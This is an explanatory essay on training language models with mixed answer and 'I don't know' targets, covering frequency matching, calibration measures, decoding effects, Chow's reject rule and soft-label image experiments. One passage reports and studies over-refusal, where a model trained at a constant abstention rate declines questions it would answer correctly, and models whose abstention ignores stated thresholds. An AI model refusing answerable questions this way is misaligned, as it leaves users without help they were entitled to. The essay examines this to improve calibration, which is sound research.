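# Does Training on Conflicting Targets for One Input Teach Calibrated Uncertainty?

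## What are conflicting targets, and what would count as calibrated uncertainty?

A language model learns from examples that each pair an input with a target, the output the model should produce for that input. Conflicting targets are different targets for the same input. Suppose a training set contains the question "Which country won the first football World Cup?" ten times. Six copies have the target "Uruguay" and four have the target "I don't know". No single reply matches all ten targets. What will the model output when someone asks the question after training?

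The model might answer every time, because most of the copies have "Uruguay" as the target. It might abstain (reply with something like "I don't know" instead of answering) about four times out of ten. Or it might have learned something more useful, which is to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong. The outcome depends largely on how the developer chose the number of abstentions. A question's mixing ratio is the share of its training copies whose target is an abstention, here 40%. A developer might set 40% for every question, or might first collect many answers from the model and choose 40% for this question because the model got it wrong 40% of the time. The ten copies are the same in both cases, but in the second case the ratios for other questions vary with how often the model gets them wrong.

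### From targets to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", giving "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

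Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so here it picks "all" on every run. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it picks "the" on about a third of runs. Lowering a setting called temperature below 1 makes sampling more like greedy decoding. The software divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax, so lower values move probability towards the most probable tokens. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1.

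For the World Cup question, the choice of decoding method matters a lot. Suppose training leaves a probability of 0.6 on "Uruguay" and 0.4 on "I don't know", and treat each reply as a single token. Sampling at temperature 1 then gives "I don't know" in four replies out of ten, and sampling at temperature 0.5 gives it in about three. Greedy decoding always gives "Uruguay", so someone who saw only greedy replies couldn't tell that the training set had contained any "I don't know" targets.

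Training sets these probabilities. A model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on pairs of inputs and targets. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each successive token of the target. Each copy with "Uruguay" therefore raises the probability of that answer, while each copy with "I don't know" raises the probability of abstaining and lowers that of the answer. A short proof shows that these effects balance when each output's probability equals its share of the targets, which is called frequency matching.

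Reinforcement learning has no targets in this sense. The model samples whole responses, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and the update makes the better-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes fine-tuning as a per-token update towards given text, while reinforcement learning works on complete responses and can also discourage bad ones. The developer can then choose how heavily to penalize errors. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, set a threshold τ and give a correct answer 1 − τ points, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention zero. With τ at 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering scores p − τ on average, so it beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than τ. The best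 policy for any one question is therefore to always answer or always abstain, whereas the fine-tuning loss on ten copies with mixed targets is lowest at a probability between 0 and 1.

### What calibration means, and what it applies to

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual example: of 100 predictions made with a probability of 0.9, 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The common summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. It is calculated by grouping predictions by their probability, finding the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

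A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 60% of a question set and reports 60% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero. Baan and colleagues list this weakness among the known problems with ECE. The AUROC addresses it by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always reports 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

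Researchers might want to calibrate several things in a language model. One is the probability the model assigns to an answer, which they read from the token probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated in this sense on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The lettered options mattered because in free text the probability of an answer is spread over its possible phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

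When a model states its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure", the stated figure need not match its token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two in seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages and English. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, both very poor. In English the two figures were about equal, so the gap between these kinds of confidence can change with the language of the question.

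The rate of abstention also needs a standard to be compared with, because a rate of 40% predicts nothing by itself. The natural standard is own accuracy, written p, which is the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that are correct. Kadavath and colleagues use the same quantity as their ground truth for whether a model "knows" an answer, and "knows" need mean no more than that here.

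Even then two policies would qualify. A model could abstain with probability 1 − p, or whenever p falls below some threshold. The threshold policy earns more under the reward of Terven and colleagues. With τ at 0.5 and p at 0.6, always answering earns 0.1 points on average, and answering 60% of the time earns 0.06. With p at 0.3, always abstaining earns zero, and answering 30% of the time loses 0.06. But an abstention probability of 1 − p keeps more information for anyone who can read it, since they can apply any threshold afterwards.

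Mixing "I don't know" into the targets directly affects how often the model abstains. It gives the model no examples of stated confidence to imitate, so if the model's stated confidence became better calibrated, that would be a side effect.

### Four possible outcomes

After training, the model could abstain more often on questions it is less likely to answer correctly. It could abstain at the same rate whether or not it knows the answer. It could undergo mode collapse, putting nearly all probability on either answering or abstaining. Or it could behave inconsistently, answering or abstaining on the same question depending on the sample or the wording.

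An example shows how the first three differ. Suppose a model's own accuracy is 0.9 on each of 100 questions and 0.3 on each of another 100, so it would be right 60% of the time if it answered them all. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions.

| Behaviour | Abstains where p = 0.9 | Abstains where p = 0.3 | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
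|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, at rate 1 − p | 10% | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Tracking, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Constant rate of 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Always answering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Always abstaining | 100% | 100% | 0% | undefined |

A model that tracks its accuracy by abstaining at rate 1 − p has the same coverage as one that abstains at a constant 40%, so the total number of abstentions doesn't distinguish them. Selective accuracy does, and so does a plot of abstention rate against the model's own accuracy, which slopes downwards if the model tracks and is flat if the rate is constant.

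The constant-rate model also abstains on 40 of the 100 questions it would usually get right. This is over-refusal. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measure it in *Alignment for Honesty* with an "over-conservativeness score", which is the share of the model's previously correct answers that become abstentions after the new training.

Yang and colleagues also define a "prudence score", which counts abstentions among the questions the model answered correctly neither before nor after training. Abstaining at the same rate on every question raises both this score and the over-conservativeness score, while abstaining mainly when the model doesn't know the answer raises prudence and keeps over-conservativeness low.

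Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, made this kind of measurement on GPT-4o without any new training. On 1,000 four-option questions, the model was right 63.7% of the time. When given an option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, it abstained on 56.6% and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy near 63.7%, so the model's abstentions were related to whether it would be right, though only weakly. After a correction for overconfidence, its abstention rate fell by about 12 percentage points for each 0.1 rise in the probability of its chosen answer, and it was equally likely to abstain or answer when that probability was about 0.77. The same probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so a simple cutoff on it should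 have picked out the correct answers much better than the model's own abstentions did.

Greedy decoding can make a model look mode-collapsed when it isn't. A model that assigns probability 0.6 to the answer and 0.4 to the abstention answers every time under greedy decoding, just like a model that assigns 0.99 to the answer. Yang and colleagues evaluate at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, as do many other experiments. To tell mode collapse from frequency matching, one has to read the probabilities or draw many samples per question.

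Some replies also fit neither category, such as those that decline to answer and then offer a guess. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, calls these partial abstention. Any count of abstentions needs a rule for classifying them.

Frequency matching makes some inconsistency across samples unavoidable. Two samples from the 60/40 model disagree about whether to answer 48% of the time. So do two samples from a model that abstains at rate 1 − p, where p is its own accuracy, on a question with p at 0.6. Inconsistency across wordings is a separate fault, because rewording a question shouldn't change the abstention rate if it doesn't change the model's accuracy.

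Models often do not follow a stated confidence threshold when deciding whether to abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that stated how confident the model should be before answering. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also compared decisions question by question and found inconsistencies that averages over the whole question set would have hidden. Without the added line, up to 40% of the questions given to a single model received a set of decisions that no fixed estimate of its accuracy could explain, such as an abstention at a low threshold and an answer at a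 higher one.

Other experiments support this. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), the researchers replaced the answer option "Unknown" with random words such as "Triangular", and abstention rates changed by at most 6.2 points. The option's meaning evidently had little effect on how often it was chosen. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that one model's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points when a user insisted on a claim and the evidence was neutral. That figure is harder to interpret because the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it could not do so counted as an abstention.

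Training can also create such a dependence. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which contained an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without the instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. A test that kept the instruction would have missed this failure, so a fair test of conflicting targets has to vary the wording of its prompts.

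### Where conflicting targets come from

Some researchers create conflicting targets on purpose. To train a model to estimate the probability that it could answer a question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and turned each into a training label, "I know" for a correct answer and "I don't know" for a wrong one. A question with 20 correct answers therefore appeared with 20 "I know" labels and 10 "I don't know" labels. Together, the 30 labels approximate a soft label, a target that is a probability distribution over outputs. The labels were used to train a classifier added to the model, not the model's written replies.

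Yang and colleagues applied a similar idea to the replies themselves. If a model answers a question correctly in nine of ten samples, their MULTISAMPLE method adds the question to the training set ten times, nine times with a correct answer and once with an abstention. The mixing ratio is then 1 − p for every question.

Disagreement among annotators, the people who write or label training data, produces unplanned conflicts. One annotator may supply an answer where another writes "I don't know", and an ambiguous question may have several defensible answers. Baan and colleagues point out that an even spread of probability can then mean either that people disagree about the label or that the model's prediction is unreliable. A 40% mixing ratio that comes from annotators reflects what those people knew, which may be unrelated to what the model knows.

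Pretraining text also contains conflicting targets, because documents contradict each other about dates, names and numbers. These targets are mostly different answers. Wen and colleagues found no research on the effect of abstentions in pretraining text.

The last source is harder to see in the data because the conflicting targets belong to slightly different inputs. A common recipe has a model answer every training question, keeps the correct answers as targets and replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", so each question has only one target. But Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found many pairs of questions that the model represents internally in almost the same way but that had received opposite targets. To measure the problem, they match each question that has an "I don't know" target with the most similar question that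 has an ordinary answer, then count how often the similarity exceeds a cutoff such as 0.97, where 1 is identical. After training by this recipe, accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 45.05% to 28.57%, which they attribute partly to these near-duplicates.

They also blame targets that go out of date. They fine-tuned a model on questions it already answered well, then tested it on another benchmark, MMLU. Its performance improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5. An "I don't know" target chosen before training may therefore no longer suit the model by the end. But an improvement need not raise performance on a question above 0.5, so the share of targets that became wrong is probably well under 69%.

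## What would a perfectly trained model do with two targets?

Take the ten copies of the World Cup question again, six with the target "Uruguay" and four with "I don't know". Suppose training continues until the loss on them can't go any lower, and treat each reply as a single token for now. If the model gives "Uruguay" probability q and "I don't know" the remaining 1 − q, each "Uruguay" copy has a loss of −ln q and each "I don't know" copy has a loss of −ln(1 − q). The average over the ten copies is

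−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

A single copy with a soft label of 60% "Uruguay" and 40% "I don't know" has exactly the same loss, which is the cross-entropy between the target shares and the model's probabilities. This equality holds for any number of outputs. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves it for randomly sampled targets. If output k makes up a share s_k of the targets and the model gives it probability q_k, a loss of −ln q_k occurs with frequency s_k, so the expected loss is −Σ s_k ln q_k.

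### Why the minimum is frequency matching

The average loss on the ten copies is 1.85 at q = 0.99, 0.98 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.67 at q = 0.6. Near-certainty is expensive because each of the four "I don't know" copies then has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. To see that no value beats 0.6, split the cross-entropy into two parts:

−Σ s_k ln q_k = −Σ s_k ln s_k + Σ s_k ln(s_k / q_k).

The first part is the entropy of the targets, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the target shares. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, the sum Σ s_k ln(q_k / s_k) is at most Σ (q_k − s_k), which is at most zero. The divergence is the negative of that sum, so it is never below zero, and it is zero only when every q_k equals s_k. The model therefore does best by matching the frequencies,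 with 0.6 on "Uruguay" and 0.4 on "I don't know".

The gradient moves the model's probabilities toward the target shares. The slope of the loss with respect to an output's logit (its score before the softmax) is q_k − 1 when that output is the target and q_k when it isn't, where q_k is the model's probability for that output. Suppose the model starts with 0.8 on "Uruguay", which is the target in six of ten copies. Each "Uruguay" copy pushes that logit up by 0.2 (times the learning rate), and each "I don't know" copy pushes it down by 0.8. The total over ten copies is 6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −2, an average push of −0.2. In general, the average slope is q_k − s_k, the model's probability minus the target share. It is zero here when the model's probability is 0.6, because the upward pushes (6 × 0.4) and the downward pushes (4 × 0.6) both total 2.4.

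The pushes from the two targets cancel only on average. A model at the minimum still gets a push of 0.4 or 0.6 from every copy. By Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's formula, the variance of the push is s(1 − s), which is 0.24 here. A model that trains on one copy at a time with a fixed learning rate will therefore hover around 0.6. Training on the soft label has the same minimum without this noise. Experiments are needed to show how much this difference matters in practice.

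Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, works out when a simplified model that trains only its last layer can reach the minimum loss on a whole training set. The analysis groups repeated contexts and counts how often each token follows them. For example, different documents continue "She is excellent at her role as a" with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". The model must meet two conditions to reach the minimum. First, the difference between the logits of two tokens that follow a context must equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. For the World Cup question, this is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Second, tokens that never follow the context must have a probability of zero, which a softmax can only approach as the weights grow. A real model can therefore get very close to the target frequencies but never match them exactly.

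The second condition can fail if the model represents two questions identically but their targets differ. Suppose the target is always an answer for one question and always an abstention for the other. The probability of abstaining would have to approach 0 on the first and 1 on the second, but the model gives both questions the same probabilities. If the questions appear equally often, the model minimizes its loss by giving abstention a 50% probability on each. The near-duplicate questions that Zhu and colleagues found would push a model toward intermediate probabilities like this.

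A weaker kind of matching still holds in such cases. If we add the same number to the abstention logit on every question, the slope of the loss with respect to that number is the average difference between the model's abstention probability and the mixing ratio. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the average difference is zero too. The model therefore abstains about as often overall as the training targets do, even if it can't tell which questions had the high ratios. If it can't tell the questions apart at all, the result is constant-rate abstention at the average ratio.

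Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. They take every response to which the model gives a probability above some cutoff, and multiply those probabilities by the same factor. If the total probability of those responses differs from their share of the training text, some choice of factor would lower the loss.

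### The choice comes at the first token that differs

Most replies have several tokens, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimizing the loss for targets of this kind again means minimizing a KL divergence, this time between distributions over whole replies. A perfectly trained model therefore gives the complete reply "I don't know" a probability of 0.4.

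The two targets conflict at only one token. At the first position, six copies have the start of "Uruguay" and four have "I", so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. After "I", every copy continues with "don't" and then "know", so those tokens get a probability of 1 and the whole reply gets 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4. If the targets were "The answer is Uruguay" and "The answer is not known to me", they would share their first three words and the 60/40 split would come at the fourth.

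If one target is the beginning of another, the longer target can never have the higher probability. To produce "Uruguay, but I'm not sure", for example, the model must first produce "Uruguay". Zhang and colleagues point out that adding an end-of-reply token to each target solves this, because the model then splits its probability between ending the reply after "Uruguay" and continuing with a comma.

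Some evidence suggests that existing models also make the choice this early. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) collected about 3,000 chats of four kinds: harmful requests that a model should refuse, ordinary requests, thanks and greetings. They recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply and classified each chat by the three others with the most similar probabilities. The classification was correct for 99.4% to 99.8% of chats on five open models, and for 97.4% on GPT-4o and 97.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where only the top 20 tokens were available. For the two reasoning models, they inserted an empty reasoning section so that the first token would belong to the reply.

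Harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so these figures probably overstate how clearly the first token would mark an "I don't know" answer to a factual question. Two smaller observations are closer to that case. First-token probabilities were close to those for refusals when requests had missing information, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, and when a request asked for a Black Forest cake recipe that the system prompt forbade.

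Fine-tuning can also produce an accurate split in practice. Zhang and colleagues asked three models for a random number between 1 and 10, and before tuning, two put over 60% of the probability on five. They then fine-tuned the models with all ten numbers as equally common targets. The entropy of 1,000 sampled replies was then between 2.28 and 2.30, compared with 2.30 for a perfectly even split. They also fine-tuned models on five kinds of random choice and tested them on a sixth, using categories such as names, fruits and occupations. Outputs became more varied on the sixth kind too, which suggests a learned mix can carry over to new prompts.

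### Three unseen questions

A model may abstain the right proportion of the time and still make bad decisions. We can't detect this on the training questions, because every copy that has an answer as its target has the correct one. A perfectly trained model is therefore right whenever it answers those questions, whatever the mixing ratio.

Kalai and colleagues prove that including abstentions in the training text doesn't remove a model's errors on questions whose answers it hasn't learned. In their setting, each question in the text is followed by the correct answer with some probability, and otherwise by an abstention. The answers are arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which the model can't work out from other facts. A calibrated model has to answer about as often as the text does, including on questions whose answers it never saw. Suppose 20% of the training examples are answers to questions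 that are answered exactly once in the text. The model will then almost certainly give wrong answers at least about 20% of the time. With 100 million examples and 365 possible dates, the bound's correction terms lower this to 18%. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it abstains more often than the text does, so further training on the same loss would teach it to answer again.

Suppose the model's accuracy on three unseen questions is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and that fine-tuning changes only how often it answers, not the relative probabilities of its answers. Abstaining at random then removes the same fraction of right and wrong answers, so the model's accuracy on each question when it does answer is unchanged. The table compares three policies that each answer an average of 1.5 of the three questions. The score is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

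| Policy | Answers where p = 0.9 | Answers where p = 0.5 | Answers where p = 0.1 | Selective accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mixing ratio of 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Mixing ratio of 1 − p | 90% | 50% | 10% | 71.3% | 0.213 |
| Likeliest questions first | 100% | 50% | 0% | 76.7% | 0.267 |

With the constant ratio, the model gives 1.5 answers on average, and the expected number of right answers is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as if it answered everything. The 0.75 right answers and 0.75 wrong ones cancel, so the expected score is zero.

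With a ratio of 1 − p, the model answers with probability p and is right with probability p, so each question contributes p² right answers on average. The three questions together give 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 1.07 right answers out of 1.5, a selective accuracy of 71.3%. The other 0.43 answers are wrong, so the average score is (1.07 − 0.43)/3 = 0.213. If the model gave the same 1.5 answers but started with the questions it was most likely to get right, it would have 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 right answers and 0.35 wrong ones. Its selective accuracy would be 76.7% and its average score 0.80/3 = 0.267.

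The benefit of the 1 − p ratio depends on how much own accuracy varies between questions. Selective accuracy under this policy is the average of p² divided by the average of p. This equals the average of p plus a second term, the variance of p divided by the average of p. For these three questions, that is 0.5 + 0.107/0.5 = 0.713. If all three had an own accuracy of 0.5, the variance would be zero and the policy would do no better than a constant ratio.

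### Chow's rule

A model that first answers the questions it is most likely to get right is applying a rule from pattern recognition, where abstaining is called rejection. The rule is to answer when the most probable answer is likely enough to be right, and to reject otherwise. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections.

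The scoring rule determines the threshold for answering. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 0.5 when L = 1, as in the table, 0.75 when L = 3 and 0.9 when L = 9. If abstaining instead loses c points, an error loses 1 and a right answer loses none, the model should answer when 1 − p is less than c.

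Random abstention can't improve on this rule. If the model answers a question with probability a, its average score on that question under the table's scoring is a × (2p − 1). This is linear in a, so the best value of a is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below it. When p is exactly 0.5, the average score is zero for every a. With a mixing ratio of 1 − p, the model earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the first question instead of 0.8, and it loses 0.08 points on the third, where abstaining would have scored zero. These two losses total 0.16 points over three questions, which accounts for the difference between the averages of 0.213 and 0.267.

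The best policy in the table tosses a coin on the second question only because the comparison fixes coverage at 50%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best policy for a required coverage accepts the lowest-risk inputs first and randomizes only among inputs exactly at the risk threshold. The same form of policy is best when the aim is to answer as much as possible while meeting a minimum accuracy. For example, the 1 − p ratio reaches 71.3% accuracy at 50% coverage. A threshold policy can reach the same accuracy by always answering the first question and answering the second 87.5% of the time, which gives 62.5% coverage.

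Franc and colleagues also show that a score only has to rank inputs correctly by risk to be enough for choosing which ones to accept. After training with a ratio of 1 − p, the abstention probabilities on the three questions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These rank the questions correctly, but a user who sees only one sampled reply sees an answer or an abstention drawn at random with those probabilities. After training with a constant ratio, the abstention probability is 0.5 on all three questions, so it can't rank them. The probabilities of the answers may still help. If the correct answer to the first question had a probability of 0.9 before training, it now has 0.45, and dividing by the total probability of answering, 0.5, recovers the 0.9.

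Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are correct, but a model's estimates of its own accuracy are often wrong. Moon tested a threshold applied outside the model. For each answer, Moon asked the model in a fresh chat whether the answer was correct, took the probability of "yes" and corrected it using labelled questions. With a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, averaged over 12 versions of open models. Without the outside threshold, and with the prompt line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain", the same models answered only 7%, with 82% accuracy.

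Moon gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The gain over always abstaining is therefore coverage × (accuracy − 0.5), where coverage is the share of questions answered. This gain averaged 0.092 for the outside threshold and 0.025 for the models' own decisions. The outside threshold scored higher because it answered more questions, although its answers were less accurate. But the correction used labels from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to another trivia set, PopQA, with a threshold of 0.75, the method scored worse than always abstaining.

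Gemma 27B's abstentions are closer to the 1 − p policy than to a sharp threshold. Kumaran and colleagues found that the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 0.39, and that its abstention rate changed gradually around that point. If the curve is logistic with the width they report, the model abstains about 5% of the time at a confidence of 0.9, 35% at 0.5 and 83% at 0.1, which is somewhat less often than under the 1 − p policy. When the researchers told the model which threshold to use, it gave its own confidence too little weight. Each extra point of confidence offset only a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

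### What greedy decoding does to the mix

The results in the table depend on sampling at temperature 1. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 and three different answers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Sampling at temperature 1 produces an answer 60% of the time. Greedy decoding abstains every time, because 0.4 is the largest single probability. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the model abstains 53% of the time (0.16/0.30).

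In the World Cup example the mixing ratio was also 0.4, but greedy decoding always answered, because a single answer had all of the remaining 0.6. Whether greedy decoding abstains therefore depends on how concentrated the answers are. Let r be the mixing ratio and m the probability of the top answer given that the model answers. Greedy decoding compares r with (1 − r)m, so it abstains when m is below r/(1 − r). This cutoff is 0.25 when r is 0.2 and 0.67 when r is 0.4. When r is 0.5 the cutoff is 1, so the model abstains on every question where it gives any probability to a second answer.

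With a constant ratio, such a model abstains at random when sampled, but under greedy decoding it applies a threshold to its top answer, much as Chow's rule recommends. At a ratio of 0.4, it answers the question with own accuracy 0.9, because the correct answer has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and abstaining has probability 0.4. On the question with own accuracy 0.1, it abstains if the wrong answers are scattered. But if one wrong answer has probability 0.8 among the answers, its overall probability is 0.48, and the model gives that answer every time. The threshold is therefore only as reliable as the model's confidence in its top answer. It is also sensitive to the ratio. At 0.5, no answer can be more probable than abstaining, so selective answering turns into what looks like mode collapse.

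If the correct answer is the most probable one, greedy decoding with a ratio of 1 − p compares 1 − p with p² and answers when p is above 0.618. Of the three questions, it answers the first and abstains on the other two. It gets the first right every time, rather than 90% of the time, because it always picks the top answer. Own accuracy can therefore be quite different from accuracy under greedy decoding.

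The wording of the targets also matters, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time rather than comparing whole replies. Suppose the answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 all begin with "The answer is". The first token is "The" with probability 0.6 and "I" with probability 0.4, so greedy decoding picks "The" and then gives the answer that had 0.3. The model now always answers where it used to always abstain, even though the distribution over replies hasn't changed. With a shared opening, a ratio of 1 − p also gives a cutoff of exactly 0.5, which is the right threshold when gains and losses are equal.

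Methods that look for the most probable complete reply can favour abstention much more strongly, because an abstention usually has a few fixed wordings, whereas an open-ended answer can have thousands. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that a rare fixed reply can therefore be the most probable one, even in a perfectly trained model. In one example, a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but the training data sometimes contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. A bad output becomes the most probable reply only if the bad outputs make up more than a third of the data. For a scientific abstract with 2^100 equally good versions, a share of about 8 × 10^−30 is enough.

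This happens in real models too. Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search to find the most probable replies of Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, the most probable reply was a tag meaning "no output". *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that this tag appears only 28 times in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. It also suggests that a refusal could be the most probable reply even when the model gives refusing a 1% probability. Greedy decoding avoids the extreme version of this problem, since a model that gives "The" a probability of 0.99 as the first word and "I" a probability of 0.01 will start to answer, however many ways the answer could continue.

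A developer can also remove the dependence on wording. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) puts a marker token at the start of every training target, one marker for refusals and another for ordinary responses. All the probability of answering is then on a single token, so in the example with three answers, greedy decoding would answer, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4. The developer can also have the model refuse whenever the refusal marker's probability is above a chosen cutoff, although the text after a marker doesn't always match it. But if the targets came from a constant mixing ratio, the refusal marker would have the same probability on every question, and no cutoff could separate the questions the model can answer correctly from the ones it can't.

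## What do soft labels and label smoothing predict?

The World Cup calculations assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss. Real networks stop short of it, and people mostly use them on inputs that weren't in the training set. Two techniques from image classification give some idea of what to expect in practice, because researchers have measured their effects on new images. One is training on soft labels, which differ for each image, much like a mixing ratio that varies with the question. The other is label smoothing, which takes the same share of probability from every target and spreads it evenly over all the possible answers, much like a ratio of 40% for every question.

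### A separate distribution for each image

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 photographs in ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck. Each is only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognize. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, recruited 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images, 200 per person. After dropping 14 people who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, uses each image's vote shares as its soft label. For example, an image that 30 people call a cat and 20 call a dog has the target 60% cat and 40% dog.

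Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network on these vote shares and, for comparison, on a single correct category per image. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images not used for training, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less closely related pictures, in which an ibex counts as a deer. More relevant here, the networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, a pattern that a uniform reduction in confidence would not produce.

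To separate the effect of soft targets in general from that of targets fitted to each image, Peterson and colleagues, in the same work, fine-tuned some networks on the average vote shares for each category, so that every picture of a cat had the same target. For a VGG network, the cross-entropy against people's votes was 0.54 with single labels, 0.42 with category averages and 0.34 with each image's own votes. The image's own votes clearly helped the network predict how people would disagree. They made less difference to predicting the true category on a new set of 2,000 images, where the three scores were 0.62, 0.51 and 0.49. For PyramidNet, another type of network, the category averages did slightly better on that set than the images' own votes. So a good part of the benefit on the usual measures came from having any plausible doubt in the targets, and fitting the targets to each image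 helped mainly with placing that doubt on the right images.

### Conflicting votes instead of soft labels

Peterson and colleagues also drew single labels at random from the votes, and the VGG network then scored 0.35, about the same as with soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran a controlled comparison of the two methods using only the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images, with 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. They trained ResNet-18, a standard network, from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). One version used the vote shares as soft labels. Another used one randomly sampled vote per image in each epoch, so the network might train on an image as a cat in one epoch and as a dog in the next. These sampled labels are conflicting targets for the same image, and by the cross-entropy identity the two versions have the same minimum.

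Their main measure is the soft negative log-likelihood (soft NLL), the cross-entropy between the annotators' votes on new images and the network's probabilities. A lower soft NLL is better. They also report the rank correlation between the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high if the network spreads its probability more widely on images that people disagree about more.

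| Training target | Soft NLL | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares as soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| One sampled vote per epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Majority vote with label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Sampled votes, shuffled across images | 2.297 | 12.0% | 0.029 | −0.01 |

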